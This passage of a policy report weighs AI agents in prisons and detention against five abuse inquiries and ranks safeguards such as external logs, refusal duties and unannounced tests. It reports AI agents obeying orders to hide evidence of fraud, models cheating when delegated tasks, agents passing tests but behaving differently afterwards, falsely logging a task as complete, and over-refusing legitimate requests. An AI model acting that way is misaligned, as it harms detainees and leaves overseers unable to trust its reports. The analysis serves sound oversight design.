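The study has limited relevance to most of the abuse in the British inquiries. It counted torture but not lesser ill-treatment, and covered police stations and prisons but not hospitals. Eves judged that the assault on D1527 at Brook House was not torture, so similar treatment elsewhere might not have been counted. Only the United Kingdom and Georgia had national monitors under the protocol at any point in the period, so the results are evidence about inspection in general much more than about the protocol.

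The Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT) commissioned the research, but Carver and Handley chose the methods and countries independently. The APT's web summary, *Does torture prevention work?*, overstates the result by claiming evidence of a reduction in "torture and ill-treatment". The APT's longer briefing correctly explains that the researchers did not measure ill-treatment other than torture.

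Carver and Handley's finding about practice also applies to software. An AI agent could notify a detainee's family within a minute of arrest. But if it texted a disconnected number and recorded the notification as complete, the file would show that the safeguard had been provided even though the family had not been told.

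## What the cases share and where an AI agent differs from a human guard

All five cases that led to inquiries had rules or checks that should have prevented harm. The table compares the cases on four questions.

| Case | Who could give the order | Who could see the act | Who answered for it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Ghraib | Unclear, with two brigades in one prison | Guards, interrogators and Red Cross visitors | Enlisted soldiers went to prison; senior officers mostly got reprimands or demotions | A junior soldier handed over photographs |
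| Brook House | A Home Office official for segregation, though staff often did not know this | Officers and nurses on the wing | The inquiry criticised named officers, G4S and the Home Office | An officer filmed secretly for the BBC |
| Muckamore Abbey | Ward staff, using sedatives that doctors prescribed in advance | Ward staff, and cameras nobody watched | Police reported 124 people to prosecutors; some cases continue | Managers checked the footage after someone reported a problem |
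| Oxevision | Ward staff, under each trust's rules | Staff with a tablet or office monitor | Undecided | Campaigners examined trusts' practices |
| Robodebt | Human Services, without legal authority | Recipients, compliance officers and government lawyers | Two former officials found corrupt, neither referred to prosecutors | Recipients protested and went to court |

All five institutions were short of staff, which is also a common reason for buying AI. But many prisons and wards are short-staffed, so the shortage alone cannot explain what went wrong in these five. No official inspector exposed the problem in any of them, though this partly reflects which events governments choose to investigate.

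Ambiguous authority is less common across the cases. It was severe at Abu Ghraib. At Brook House the rule was fairly clear, but staff did not know it. In Robodebt everyone knew which department ran the scheme, and the problem was that the law did not permit it.

Oxevision fits the comparison worst. The Lampard Inquiry has not yet decided whether the system contributed to any death, so there may be no abuse to explain.

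Robodebt differs from the other cases because its staff and software mostly did what they were told, whereas staff at Brook House and Muckamore broke rules. An AI agent that followed every written rule might have prevented some of the assaults at Brook House, but it would still have sent out Robodebt's false demands.

### Where an AI agent may do better

An AI agent does not get tired on a double shift or lose its temper when someone spits at it. This would remove one cause of violence, but people carried out much of the mistreatment in these cases calmly. Staff at Brook House segregated people for convenience before a flight, and sending Robodebt letters did not require anger.

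Complete logs are another advantage of AI agents. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that giving a task to a machine may leave more evidence than giving it to a person. But the log may still omit the reason for an act. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) imagines tax agents that pick political opponents for audits without recording that decision. An agent that chose whose cell to search could discriminate in the same way.

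The biggest advantage is probably that an operator can test an agent before using it, by repeatedly giving it a corrupt order, which a prison cannot do with a job applicant. *I must delete the evidence* tested AI models this way, instructing each one ten times to hide evidence of fraud and violence. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 refused every time, Grok-4 refused half the time, and DeepSeek v3.2 refused once. But O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone can know that an agent will obey the law as reliably when nobody is watching, or that no secret phrase will switch off its limits. A test cannot answer either question if the agent recognises it as a test.

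### Where an AI agent may do worse

*Identical copies.* Willison (2024) quotes Jason Clinton, an Anthropic security executive, as saying that every server running a Claude model loads the same unchanging file. Suppose 100 prisons receive the same unlawful order, and each has a 5 per cent chance of carrying it out. If their officers decide independently, about five prisons will comply. If one model runs all 100 prisons and responds the same way everywhere, there is a 95 per cent chance that none will comply and a 5 per cent chance that all will. The average is five in both cases, but the single model makes it far more likely that every prison complies. But a developer who finds the fault can correct every copy at once, which nobody can do with officers.

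Real models are less uniform than this. The same model can refuse an order in one run and comply in the next, which creates a different weakness. If a model refuses nine times in ten, someone who restarts it and asks ten times has about a 65 per cent chance of getting it to comply at least once. A human guard would remember the earlier requests and might tell someone about them.

*No fear of punishment.* *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) describes a warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop the medicine that protects the prisoner's sight. The prisoner's eyes are permanently damaged. He could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an "AI warden" forged the note, he could not sue it, because it is not a legal person. He would also get nothing from the state, which has immunity in the example, or from the medical staff,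 who were deceived. The example depends on a state with unusually strong immunity, and a legislature could close the gap by making the state liable for its agents. The case is still a good reason to decide who is liable before such an agent starts work.

Fear can also harm detainees by stopping staff from reporting colleagues. An AI agent has no pension to lose and wouldn't have to face the people it reported, so in principle it could report everyone.

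An AI agent has no standing outside the institution it works for, and in practice it can report only through the channels its operator gives it. Callum Tulley could go home from Brook House and talk to the BBC. Anthropic discourages its models from doing anything similar. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, considers a model that finds evidence of a massive fraud while working for the person responsible, and tells it to prefer raising concerns or declining to continue over drastic action of its own. The reasons are sensible. The model may lack context, somebody may have planted the evidence, and many copies could repeat the same mistake. An officer could also plant a false complaint to make a prison's agent send confidential files to a stranger. But while a model that follows this guidance would refuse to take part in an assault,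 it would not tell the press about one as Tulley did.

Operators usually give a model standing instructions that the people talking to it cannot read, so the instructions can change without those people noticing. Anthropic says that Claude can follow an operator's instructions without being told the reasons, as a new employee would, but should give less benefit of the doubt when the possible harm is greater. That works for an airline's chatbot but is harder to apply in a prison, where nearly every abusive instruction has an innocent reading because prisons lawfully lock people up, search them and keep them apart. "Keep him in his cell until further notice" could be a response to a threat or a punishment for complaining. If a manager adds that line at midnight and deletes it at six, the night officer may never know it was there. The model may not remember it either, whereas Sergeant Davis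 at Abu Ghraib could remember what the interrogators had asked for.

### Refusal as a check on power

Anthropic argues in its constitution that people who try to take power illegitimately have always needed others to cooperate, such as soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies. The attempt becomes difficult or impossible "when enough people refuse to go along with clearly illegitimate actions". AI could remove this check by doing these people's work. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such attempts require, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks.

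Dennis Thompson uses the same phrase in "the problem of many hands" for nearly the opposite worry, that responsibility disappears when many people contribute to a harm. Both can be true, because each extra person might refuse but might also assume that a colleague will refuse.

Anthropic's argument concerns coups and similar seizures of power. O'Keefe et al. extend it to ordinary officials with power over powerless people, using prisons as their example. The record at Abu Ghraib gives this extension some support. One navy dog handler told U.S. Army investigators that he had answered a call to search a cell, realised what was going on and left. He said the other navy handlers then refused two further calls because of what had happened to him. So one man's refusal made the next ones easier, which would not happen if someone could simply restart him. Clear rules do not explain the refusals,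 since William Kimbro, the navy handler whom Taguba praised, testified in The Torture Database's *Taguba Report Annex 89* (2004) that the handlers had received no instruction on using force.

One reply is that most people comply, as most of Milgram's volunteers did. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes Milgram's suggestion that obedience might be "a prepotent impulse overriding training in ethics, sympathy, and moral conduct". Another Abu Ghraib handler, who let his dog bark at detainees to break them down, said in a statement in The Torture Database, "We were asked. I don't know if we had authority." According to the U.S. Army summary of Fay's findings, 27 people in the intelligence brigade had allegedly encouraged or joined in abuse, or broken interrogation rules. At Brook House, nobody else in D1527's cell reported the assault.

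How much refusal matters depends on how many people an abusive act needs. A coup needs thousands, so it can fail even if most soldiers obey, but a beating needs only one or two. When Specialist Kennel asked for paperwork at Abu Ghraib, the interrogators could still turn to Corporal Graner. Refusal is therefore a weak check on the kind of violence that most of these inquiries examined. It is a stronger check on schemes such as Robodebt, which would have needed far more staff to reach hundreds of thousands of people by hand.

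The useful check on a beating is that someone who knows about it may report it. If 20 staff learn of an assault and each has only a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 64 per cent. This assumes that they decide independently, which is optimistic, because people who expect a colleague to speak up are less likely to do so themselves. If the staff were instead 20 copies of a model that all respond alike, the chance of any report would be only 5 per cent. The operator's choice of model could make reporting almost certain or rule it out.

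### Do models refuse less often than people?

Köbis and colleagues made the most direct comparison. Participants wrote instructions for someone else to report die rolls, with higher reports earning more money. Other people and four language models then received the instructions. In a second version, the task was to declare income, and the tax went to the Red Cross. When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, people carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of them, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task.

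Most people refused here, probably because nobody was standing over them, whereas most of Milgram's volunteers obeyed. A guard with a sergeant beside him is closer to Milgram's volunteers, so the gap between people and models might be smaller for that guard.

The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and *I must delete the evidence* shows that some newer ones refuse much more reliably. The attempts to fix the problem are more worrying, because a general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on three of the four models. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of each instruction, worked best, but to use this method in a prison, officials would have to anticipate each abuse and ban it by name.

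Training a model to refuse more is not a complete solution, because some refusals harm the people in custody. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users get around rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. A decent officer will sometimes let a man in custody phone his daughter after phone hours, but an AI agent might refuse.

Anthropic's promise also has limits that matter in custody. The constitution covers only the company's general-access models, so a specialised model sold to a government could work differently. Its absolute prohibitions cover things like mass-casualty weapons and extreme seizures of power but do not mention torture or unlawful detention, which Claude is meant to avoid by using its judgment. An expert comment published by the University of Oxford (2026) points out that the constitution never uses the term "human rights",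 although the 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The comment gives the right to liberty as an example of a protection that could matter.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* observes that conscientious objection is a framework we reserve for those with genuine moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. But a prisoner has little reason to care whether the agent that refuses to hurt him has a conscience, compared with how easily someone can remove that refusal. Anthropic asks Claude not to resist retraining through the company's legitimate processes, which is wise while nobody can verify a model's values. It also means that the prisoner's protection depends on the developer and on whoever can pressure the developer.

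Willingness to refuse every unlawful order would not be a complete safeguard. Ghiotto (2025), writing about American soldiers' duty to disobey such orders, notes that this safeguard works only when the orders are in fact unlawful. The law is often unclear to the person who receives the order, as it was to Robodebt's compliance officers.

### Keep AI out of coercive roles

Warren, Ballard and Anderson take this position on AI agents in criminal justice. The Council of Europe's draft explanatory report takes the same position on automating devices that remotely immobilise people on probation.

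The best support in the cases for banning AI agents from deciding on and carrying out coercive measures is that replacing junior staff removes witnesses such as Darby and Tulley. The main objection is that a ban leaves detainees with human staff, whose abuses these inquiries documented. The ban would also still allow systems that only recommend, such as Michigan's classification software, and these can influence staff almost as strongly as systems that decide.

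O'Keefe et al. take no firm view on whether governments should be barred from using AI agents, but they give reasons to doubt a ban. Agents could improve public services, governments may need trusted AI to oversee untrusted AI, and countries that hold back may fall behind their rivals. The last reason is weak for prisons, since no country gains an advantage over another by segregating prisoners faster. The oversight argument is stronger, but an agent that checks incident forms against injury records doesn't need the power to lock anyone up.

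### Let a human decide each coercive act

Singapore's prison service takes this position on the use of force, and the Council of Europe takes a similar one on decisions that follow a risk assessment. In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) want people to lead the auditing, and to define and record each agent's objectives so that responsibility can be traced to a human.

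This position is attractive because somebody has to answer for each act. Its weakness is the mixed evidence on human review, which worked fairly well in Allegheny County but much less well for the radiologists or in Robodebt. Almeida and colleagues themselves warn that agents act faster than people can oversee them. This matters more in a fight than for segregation, where the decision can usually wait ten minutes.

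Exactly what the human decides also matters. In another part of their study, Köbis and colleagues had people either report die rolls themselves or delegate the reporting to a simple program.

| How the person reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Gave the program exact rules | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train it | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

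The dial let people profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it, much as "make sure he has a bad night" let people at Abu Ghraib call for abuse without spelling it out. A governor who tells an agent to "keep the wing calm" has made a human decision, but has not decided to lock up any particular man. This position is worth defending only if it requires a named person to order the specific act against the specific person. With that requirement, it is the strongest of the three for confinement and penalties. For physical force by a machine, the case for a ban is at least as strong, because an officer in a control room cannot judge every push.

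### Allow more where AI abuses less than people do

If an agent injured fewer prisoners than officers do, insisting on officers would mean more injuries. O'Keefe et al. come closest to this position, but they would test whether agents obey the law rather than compare them with staff. They argue that although some bad people are unavoidable, we can refuse to deploy bad agents, and they would allow agents that are demonstrably and rigorously law-following to work in prison administration. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want to require the government to prove this before deployment, perhaps as a condition of congressional funding. Anthropic likewise expects to give its models more autonomy as trust in them grows.

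Nobody has yet compared agents with officers in a real prison, and proving that agents commit less abuse would take a lot of data. Suppose officers abuse someone in one of every 500 uses of force. An agent would need about 1,500 uses of force without a single abuse before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that its rate was lower. That assumes later uses of force would resemble those 1,500, and a software update could make the record out of date. Obeying the law is also a low standard where the law permits a great deal, such as holding people at Brook House with no time limit.

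The behavior of human staff is just as hard to measure. Before 2017, anyone who used Muckamore's inspection reports as the benchmark would have concluded that no machine could do better than the staff.

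## Safeguards that the cases support

Suppose an AI agent controls the doors of 60 rooms in an immigration removal centre. It locks them at 9pm, unlocks them at 8am, and opens a door sooner if there is a fire or someone is ill. A contractor runs the centre for the government. At 11.40 one night, the contractor's manager types, "Keep the man in room 14 locked in until I say otherwise." The man had complained about an officer that afternoon. The manager gives no reason, and under the centre's rules only a government official may segregate anyone.

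The example is invented, but some managers at Brook House did avoid asking for approval by calling a case urgent. Nine safeguards could keep the man from spending the next day behind that door, or at least make it likely that someone finds out. The table ranks them by strength of evidence, with controlled experiments counting most, then comparisons between countries, then single cases. Mixed results lower a safeguard's rank.

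| Rank | Safeguard | Failure it mainly answers | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records held and read outside the operator | Weak oversight | A randomised trial of cameras in a jail |
| 2 | Written limits and one commander | Ambiguous authority | Experiments with AI agents; Abu Ghraib |
| 3 | A duty to refuse and report | Weak oversight | Tests in which some AI models refused reliably |
| 4 | A named official with legal liability | Diffused responsibility | Less torture where states prosecuted torturers |
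| 5 | Acts reserved to people | Diffused responsibility | Studies of human review, with mixed results |
| 6 | Review of patterns across incidents | Weak oversight | Patterns missed at Muckamore and Brook House |
| 7 | Complaints that reach someone who can stop the system | Weak oversight | Mostly discouraging results for complaints bodies |
| 8 | Unannounced tests | Weak oversight | Little, since unannounced inspections failed at Muckamore |
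| 9 | An end date | Diffused responsibility | None beyond argument |

Safeguards next to each other in the ranking are close, and someone who distrusts simulated tests of AI would rank legal liability above refusal. A low rank is no reason to leave out a safeguard that takes few resources to add.

### Records held and read outside the operator

Every message to the agent and every command to a door should be recorded within seconds on a server that the contractor cannot edit. An inspectorate could hold this server. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that enforcement after an agent has finished needs evidence of who was responsible, what authority the agent acted under and what it did, and that this evidence is not readily available without a register of agents. For room 14, the record would show the manager's name, no approval from the official, and a door still shut at 8.01. An inspector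 could find such cases by searching for doors that stayed shut without an approval.

The best evidence on recording comes from body-worn cameras. At least ten American state prison systems had begun to introduce them by 2023, according to *Comparing the Uses and Benefits of Stationary Cameras Versus Body-Worn Cameras* (2023), by the US research organisation CNA. But almost nobody had tested whether the cameras change what happens in custody.

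Cunningham, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of the Impact of Body-Worn Cameras*, describe the first such trial they knew of. It took place in a Loudoun County, Virginia, jail that held about 222 people. Each month for a year, the researchers randomly chose six of the jail's 12 units, and deputies working there wore cameras. The main outcome was the number of incidents in which a resident resisted and deputies responded.

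| | Without cameras | With cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents over the year | 62 | 35 |
| Estimated incidents per unit each month | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Estimated injuries to residents per unit each month | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Cost of staff time to investigate one incident | $536 | $1,959 |

After adjusting for differences between units, the researchers estimated that cameras cut incidents by about 40 per cent and injuries by about 58 per cent. The injury figure is uncertain because only 18 incidents injured anyone, and all the injuries appeared minor. Weapon use was rare and did not measurably change. Most residents stayed less than two weeks, so the result may not apply to a prison where officers and prisoners have known each other for years.

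Cameras presumably worked because deputies and residents knew that someone might watch the footage. An AI agent has no reputation to protect, so recording it will not have the same effect. But the manager has a reputation, and may not send the message if he knows an outsider will see his name on it.

The jail's own supervisors reviewed the footage in the trial, so it did not test review by outsiders. Support for outside review comes from Muckamore and from the 16-country study of torture prevention, which linked independent monitoring with less torture.

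The main expense of recording is reviewing the records. In the Loudoun trial, the lieutenant who led each investigation spent 12 hours on it when there was body-camera footage and two hours when there was not. Total spending on investigations was about twice as high in the units with cameras, although they had far fewer incidents.

The agent's log can also be wrong. If a manager phones a junior officer and has him type an instruction, the log will name the junior officer, not the manager. An officer could bolt a door by hand while the log shows that the agent unlocked it at 8am, so the doors need sensors that work independently of the agent.

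### Written limits and one commander

A written list should specify which door commands the agent may carry out and who may give them. The contractor's manager could ask for a door to open early, but only the government official on duty could order a door to stay shut. A rota that the contractor cannot edit would name that official for every hour of the night. The agent would pass the manager's message to that official.

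Putting this list in the agent's instructions is not enough. When Okamoto and colleagues told their purchasing chatbots that a manager had given blanket permission to use any supplier, compliance with an environmental rule fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and penalty. Deadlines reduced compliance even more. When the user was in a hurry and the rule was stated as a fact and weakly enforced, none of the 12 models obeyed it more than 9 per cent of the time. Adding an instruction to follow every law regardless of the user's request restored full compliance in only one model.

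Models may be more careful about locking a man in than about choosing a toner supplier. But a manager who wants a door kept shut will very likely say that it is urgent. The door controller, a separate and much simpler program, should therefore reject any command to keep a door shut past 8am that lacks the official's electronic approval. It then matters much less whether someone has persuaded the agent to keep the door shut.

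In the same experiment, most models obeyed every time when the rule was a command with no mention of a penalty. Mentioning a small fine cut one model's compliance from 100 to 34 per cent, apparently because it weighed the fine against the savings. An operator should therefore keep the contract's list of financial penalties out of the agent's instructions. An agent that knows an upheld complaint costs the contractor £173, as one did at Brook House, might make the same calculation.

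If the manager and the official give conflicting orders, the agent should follow the official's. If two officials disagree, or the rota is blank, the agent should take no new coercive action. For a door, that has to mean keeping to the published timetable, because an agent that does nothing at 8am leaves the man locked in. If unlocking the door would be dangerous, the agent should also call officers to it.

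One named commander would have helped at Abu Ghraib. In experiments with AI teams, a single safety lead who could change others' work helped more than telling every agent to be responsible. This safeguard requires an official on call every night. To save money, a ministry might have one official cover ten centres, and that person could end up approving requests without reading them.

### A duty to refuse and report

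Software limits stop only the abuses that somebody foresaw. The manager could instead tell the agent to record door 14 as faulty and book the engineer for Monday. The agent might have permission for each step, so it would refuse only if it recognised the purpose.

O'Keefe et al. call their version of this duty "law-following AI". Such an agent refuses illegal orders and won't carry out lawful ones by illegal means. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", a loyal agent that obeys the law only when breaking it could cause trouble for the person it serves. A henchman told to keep room 14 locked would consider how likely anyone was to find out.

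The proposal by O'Keefe et al. concentrates on basic laws, such as constitutional rights and the main criminal offences. It does not require translating statutes into code, since language models can already read and reason about legal texts. In a doubtful case, the agent might predict how a court would rule, assuming that the judge is not bribed and no evidence is hidden. O'Keefe et al. want proof before deployment that an agent is law-following, and they suggest that courts might set aside official orders from agents that are not.

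The first step is to fill a legal gap. O'Keefe (2025) concedes in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that the law imposes duties on persons, so an AI agent currently has no more duty to follow it than a cow does. The proposed solution is to give agents legal duties without legal rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks this is the most feasible part of the plan, because Spain and the United Kingdom already regulate investment funds that are not legal persons but can face lawsuits or penalties.

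Hernandez Delgado doubts the technical part. An agent may learn to look law-abiding in tests and behave differently afterwards, which the paper calls "performative compliance". Another problem is whether the agent should follow the letter or the spirit of the law. An agent that followed only the letter of a rule against keeping doors locked past 8am could unlock room 14 for one minute and lock it again. To follow the spirit, it has to judge the rule's purpose, which brings back the disagreements about values that relying on law was meant to avoid.

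*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises other criticisms from a 2025 meeting of more than forty scholars. Lawmakers write some rules without expecting anyone to enforce them every time, but an agent might enforce them without exception. It might also learn to refuse requests from men more often than from women because men commit more violent crime. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) supports the general idea but warns that models whose answers vary at random could make official decisions more arbitrary, so that two people in the same position are treated differently.

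O'Keefe et al. themselves raise two further problems. An American president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and it is unclear whether an agent should ever refuse to follow one. If every agent obeyed the latest court ruling, one judge's mistake could change how all of them behaved.

These criticisms are good reasons not to rely on refusal alone, but weaker reasons to do without it. An agent that refuses most unlawful orders is better than one that refuses none, provided the other safeguards still work when it fails to refuse. Refusal suits room 14 well because the rule specifies who may segregate someone. It would help much less when the ground for segregation is vague, such as "good order and discipline", the usual ground at Brook House.

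Refusing an order is also different from reporting it. If the door agent only refuses, the manager can ask an officer with a key to carry out the order instead. In *I must delete the evidence*, a chief executive told an agent to delete messages from an employee who had discovered fraud and was lying injured in the basement. Across 16 models and 160 runs, the agent refused in 55 but tried to get help in only 16, and ten of those 16 runs came from one model, GPT-5.2. An operator that tested only for refusal would not find out whether its agent tries to get help.

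The agent therefore needs a way to report, such as a fixed message to the duty official and an outside monitor. The main drawback is false alarms. A centre with sixty doors has 21,900 door-nights a year, so an agent that wrongly reported 1 per cent of them would send about four false reports a week. Staff at one centre could handle that number, but the combined total would be too much for a monitor responsible for fifty centres.

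### A named official with legal liability

The duty official answers for the night's orders. A more senior person should answer for the system as a whole, have the power to switch it off, and be legally liable for harm they should have prevented. If the contractor installed an update that accidentally removed the approval check, and the man stayed locked in until noon, the contractor could blame the software company, and the company could say the contractor should have tested the update. A named official with a duty to make sure someone tested it could not pass on the blame so easily.

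The 16-country study found a link between prosecutions and less torture. This gives some support to personal liability, but the link concerns people who took part in torture more than managers who failed to prevent it.

Letting victims sue the government is a weaker substitute. O'Keefe and Winter's workshop report gives reasons including legal immunity and the common practice of paying damages on an official's behalf. Few participants disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human staff. O'Keefe et al. suggest that the US Congress could create a new right to sue the federal government when its lawless AI agents hurt someone, and remove immunities that would block the claim. This would at least compensate the man in room 14, although taxpayers would pay.

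Liability makes officials cautious, and in custody that often means keeping people confined. An official who is liable when a detainee attacks someone, but not when a detainee is wrongly confined, will prefer confinement. The law should make officials liable for both. To keep the post from existing mainly to provide someone to blame, the law should also excuse an official who asked for engineers or money and did not get them.

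### Acts reserved to people

An agent should not decide to use force, segregate someone, extend their detention or sedate them, because these acts can do severe harm before anyone can correct a mistake. A person should decide, and should also have evidence that did not come from the agent.

| Act | Who should decide | What they should do first |
|---|---|---|
| Force | An officer who is present | Try to resolve the situation by talking, if there is time |
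| Segregation | An official outside the contractor | Speak to the person |
| Longer detention | A judge, or an official independent of the centre | Hear the person or their lawyer |
| Sedation | A doctor or nurse | Examine the patient |

Studies of radiologists, passport officers and child welfare staff give mixed results on how well people catch a machine's mistakes, but access to independent information seems to help. For room 14, a two-minute phone call could provide this. The official would probably learn about the afternoon's complaint, which the manager's message left out.

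Such calls take time, and some will wake people up. If a ministry bought the agent to save on night staff, the calls may use up part of the saving.

A reserved act can also happen without anyone ordering it. The agent might delay unlocking room 14 for a headcount, then for cleaning, then because an officer is late. To prevent this, the rule should define the act by what happens to the person. For example, keeping a door shut for more than 15 minutes past its scheduled unlocking time could count as segregation, however the software labels it.

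### Review of patterns across incidents

Suppose six months of records show that there were 14 late unlockings, that the same manager asked for 11 of them, and that nine of the 11 men affected had complained within the previous two days. An inspector who read the files one at a time could accept an excuse for each and miss the pattern.

A review of this kind could have exposed the rising violence at Muckamore and the missing suicide-risk reports at Brook House. This safeguard ranks only sixth because neither case shows that anyone would have acted on the findings.

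Software can search far more incidents than a person can, but people still have to investigate what it finds.

*Hypothetical calculation: software reviews 1,000 restraints, of which 20 are unlawful. It catches 90 per cent of the unlawful ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.*

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful restraints | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Lawful restraints | 49 | 931 | 980 |
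| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Nearly three quarters of the flags would point to staff who had acted lawfully, so nobody should face discipline because of a flag alone. If each flag took 12 hours to investigate, the time the lead investigator in Loudoun County needed, the 67 flags would take about 800 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person. Investigating all 1,000 restraints the same way would take about seven people a year. The software would save a great deal of work, but the operator would still need to pay a half-time investigator to turn the flags into findings.

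Cutting the time per flag to two hours would make an investigator depend mostly on what staff had written, which was the weakness of the inspections at Muckamore. An investigator who finds that most flags are false may also start to dismiss them, as ward staff did with Oxevision's alerts.

The software would miss two unlawful restraints. A random check of 50 unflagged cases would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including either one. The software could also learn the wrong standard. If its makers trained it on Brook House's files and labelled as lawful every restraint that managers had approved, its results would largely match the managers' decisions.

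### Complaints that reach someone who can stop the system

When a man locked in his room presses his call button, the call should reach a person outside the contractor who can have the door opened at once. If he can only complain to a chatbot that promises a reply within five working days, he stays locked in. The person who takes the call should also be able to suspend the agent if other rooms may have the same problem.

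Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that stopping an AI system requires a switch and laws that settle who may stop what, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 that remained after checks, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped it, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for economic and social harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. The removal centre should plan for both kinds of gap by giving the person who takes the call the authority to open door 14 and giving a nearby officer a key that works without the software.

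Only seven of the 40 AI governance instruments that Perez examined had binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully explained when it could start again. A rule for the door agent could require the named official to find the fault and sign a statement about it before the agent resumed.

Giving everyone the power to stop a system can also fail. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and whose shirt then tightened around his throat. Passengers walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button beside him, and he died ten days later. A centre should therefore make one person on each shift responsible for answering these calls.

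Complaints bodies did poorly in the 16-country study unless they had strong powers. Even when detained people are given a new channel, they may not use it. When Cunningham and colleagues invited residents of the Loudoun jail to complete an online survey, only 13 did so in four weeks, and no former resident accepted their offer of a paid interview. Surveys differ from complaints, but the response suggests that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

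This safeguard requires paying someone to take the calls, and it will lead to some unnecessary stops. Suspending the agent at 8am because of one door would leave officers to unlock the other 59 by hand. The person who takes the call should be free to open a single door immediately, but should have to give a reason for suspending the whole system.

### Unannounced tests that resemble normal work

An inspector could test the agent by sending a false order from the manager's account on an ordinary night: "Keep 22 in tomorrow, will explain later." The agent should refuse the order and report it. The door controller would secretly block any resulting command, so that a failed test would not lock anyone in. Inspectors should also test whether the duty official approves a segregation request with no stated reason.

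The tests must look ordinary so that the agent does not recognise them as tests. Okamoto and colleagues put theirs in a workplace chat for this reason. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which measures whether agents break European Union law, uses innocent-looking requests that could lead to unlawful actions. It also keeps some questions private so that developers cannot train a model on the answers.

A few tests prove little. An agent that wrongly obeys one such order in 20 has a 36 per cent chance of passing 20 tests in a row. Inspectors would need about 60 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. At one test a week, that would take more than a year, and they would have to start again after a major update.

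The agent might still notice something odd, such as an order about a room whose occupant left that morning. Inspectors can test only for abuses they have thought of. And if managers learn that false orders go out in their names, a manager who sent a real abusive order could claim it was a test. Inspectors would need to keep a sealed list of their tests to disprove this.

### An end date unless someone renews the powers

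The agent's authority over the doors could expire after a year unless the named official renewed it. Before renewing it, the official would have to publish the number of late unlockings, refusals and failed tests. Supporters would then have to justify keeping the agent, whereas without an end date its critics have to persuade the government to switch it off.

Robodebt continued for more than two and a half years after the tribunal ruling against averaging. If the scheme had expired each year unless renewed, someone would have had to sign a renewal at least twice in that time. This might have made no difference, since officials who ignored legal advice could also have ignored the ruling when they signed. None of the five cases had such a rule, so the argument for it is untested.

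If approval expires only on a set date, an update installed the week after renewal would go unreviewed until the next one. Hernandez Delgado suggests treating an AI agent somewhat like a Spanish investment fund, which needs a regulator's permission to operate, and requiring a new review whenever developers substantially retrain the agent or its abilities increase sharply. For the door agent, replacing the underlying model should end the old approval.

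Preparing for renewal might take a few weeks of staff time a year. The larger expense is keeping enough trained night officers to run the centre without the agent. If the contractor has dismissed them, an official will probably renew, because refusing would leave nobody to open the 60 locked doors.
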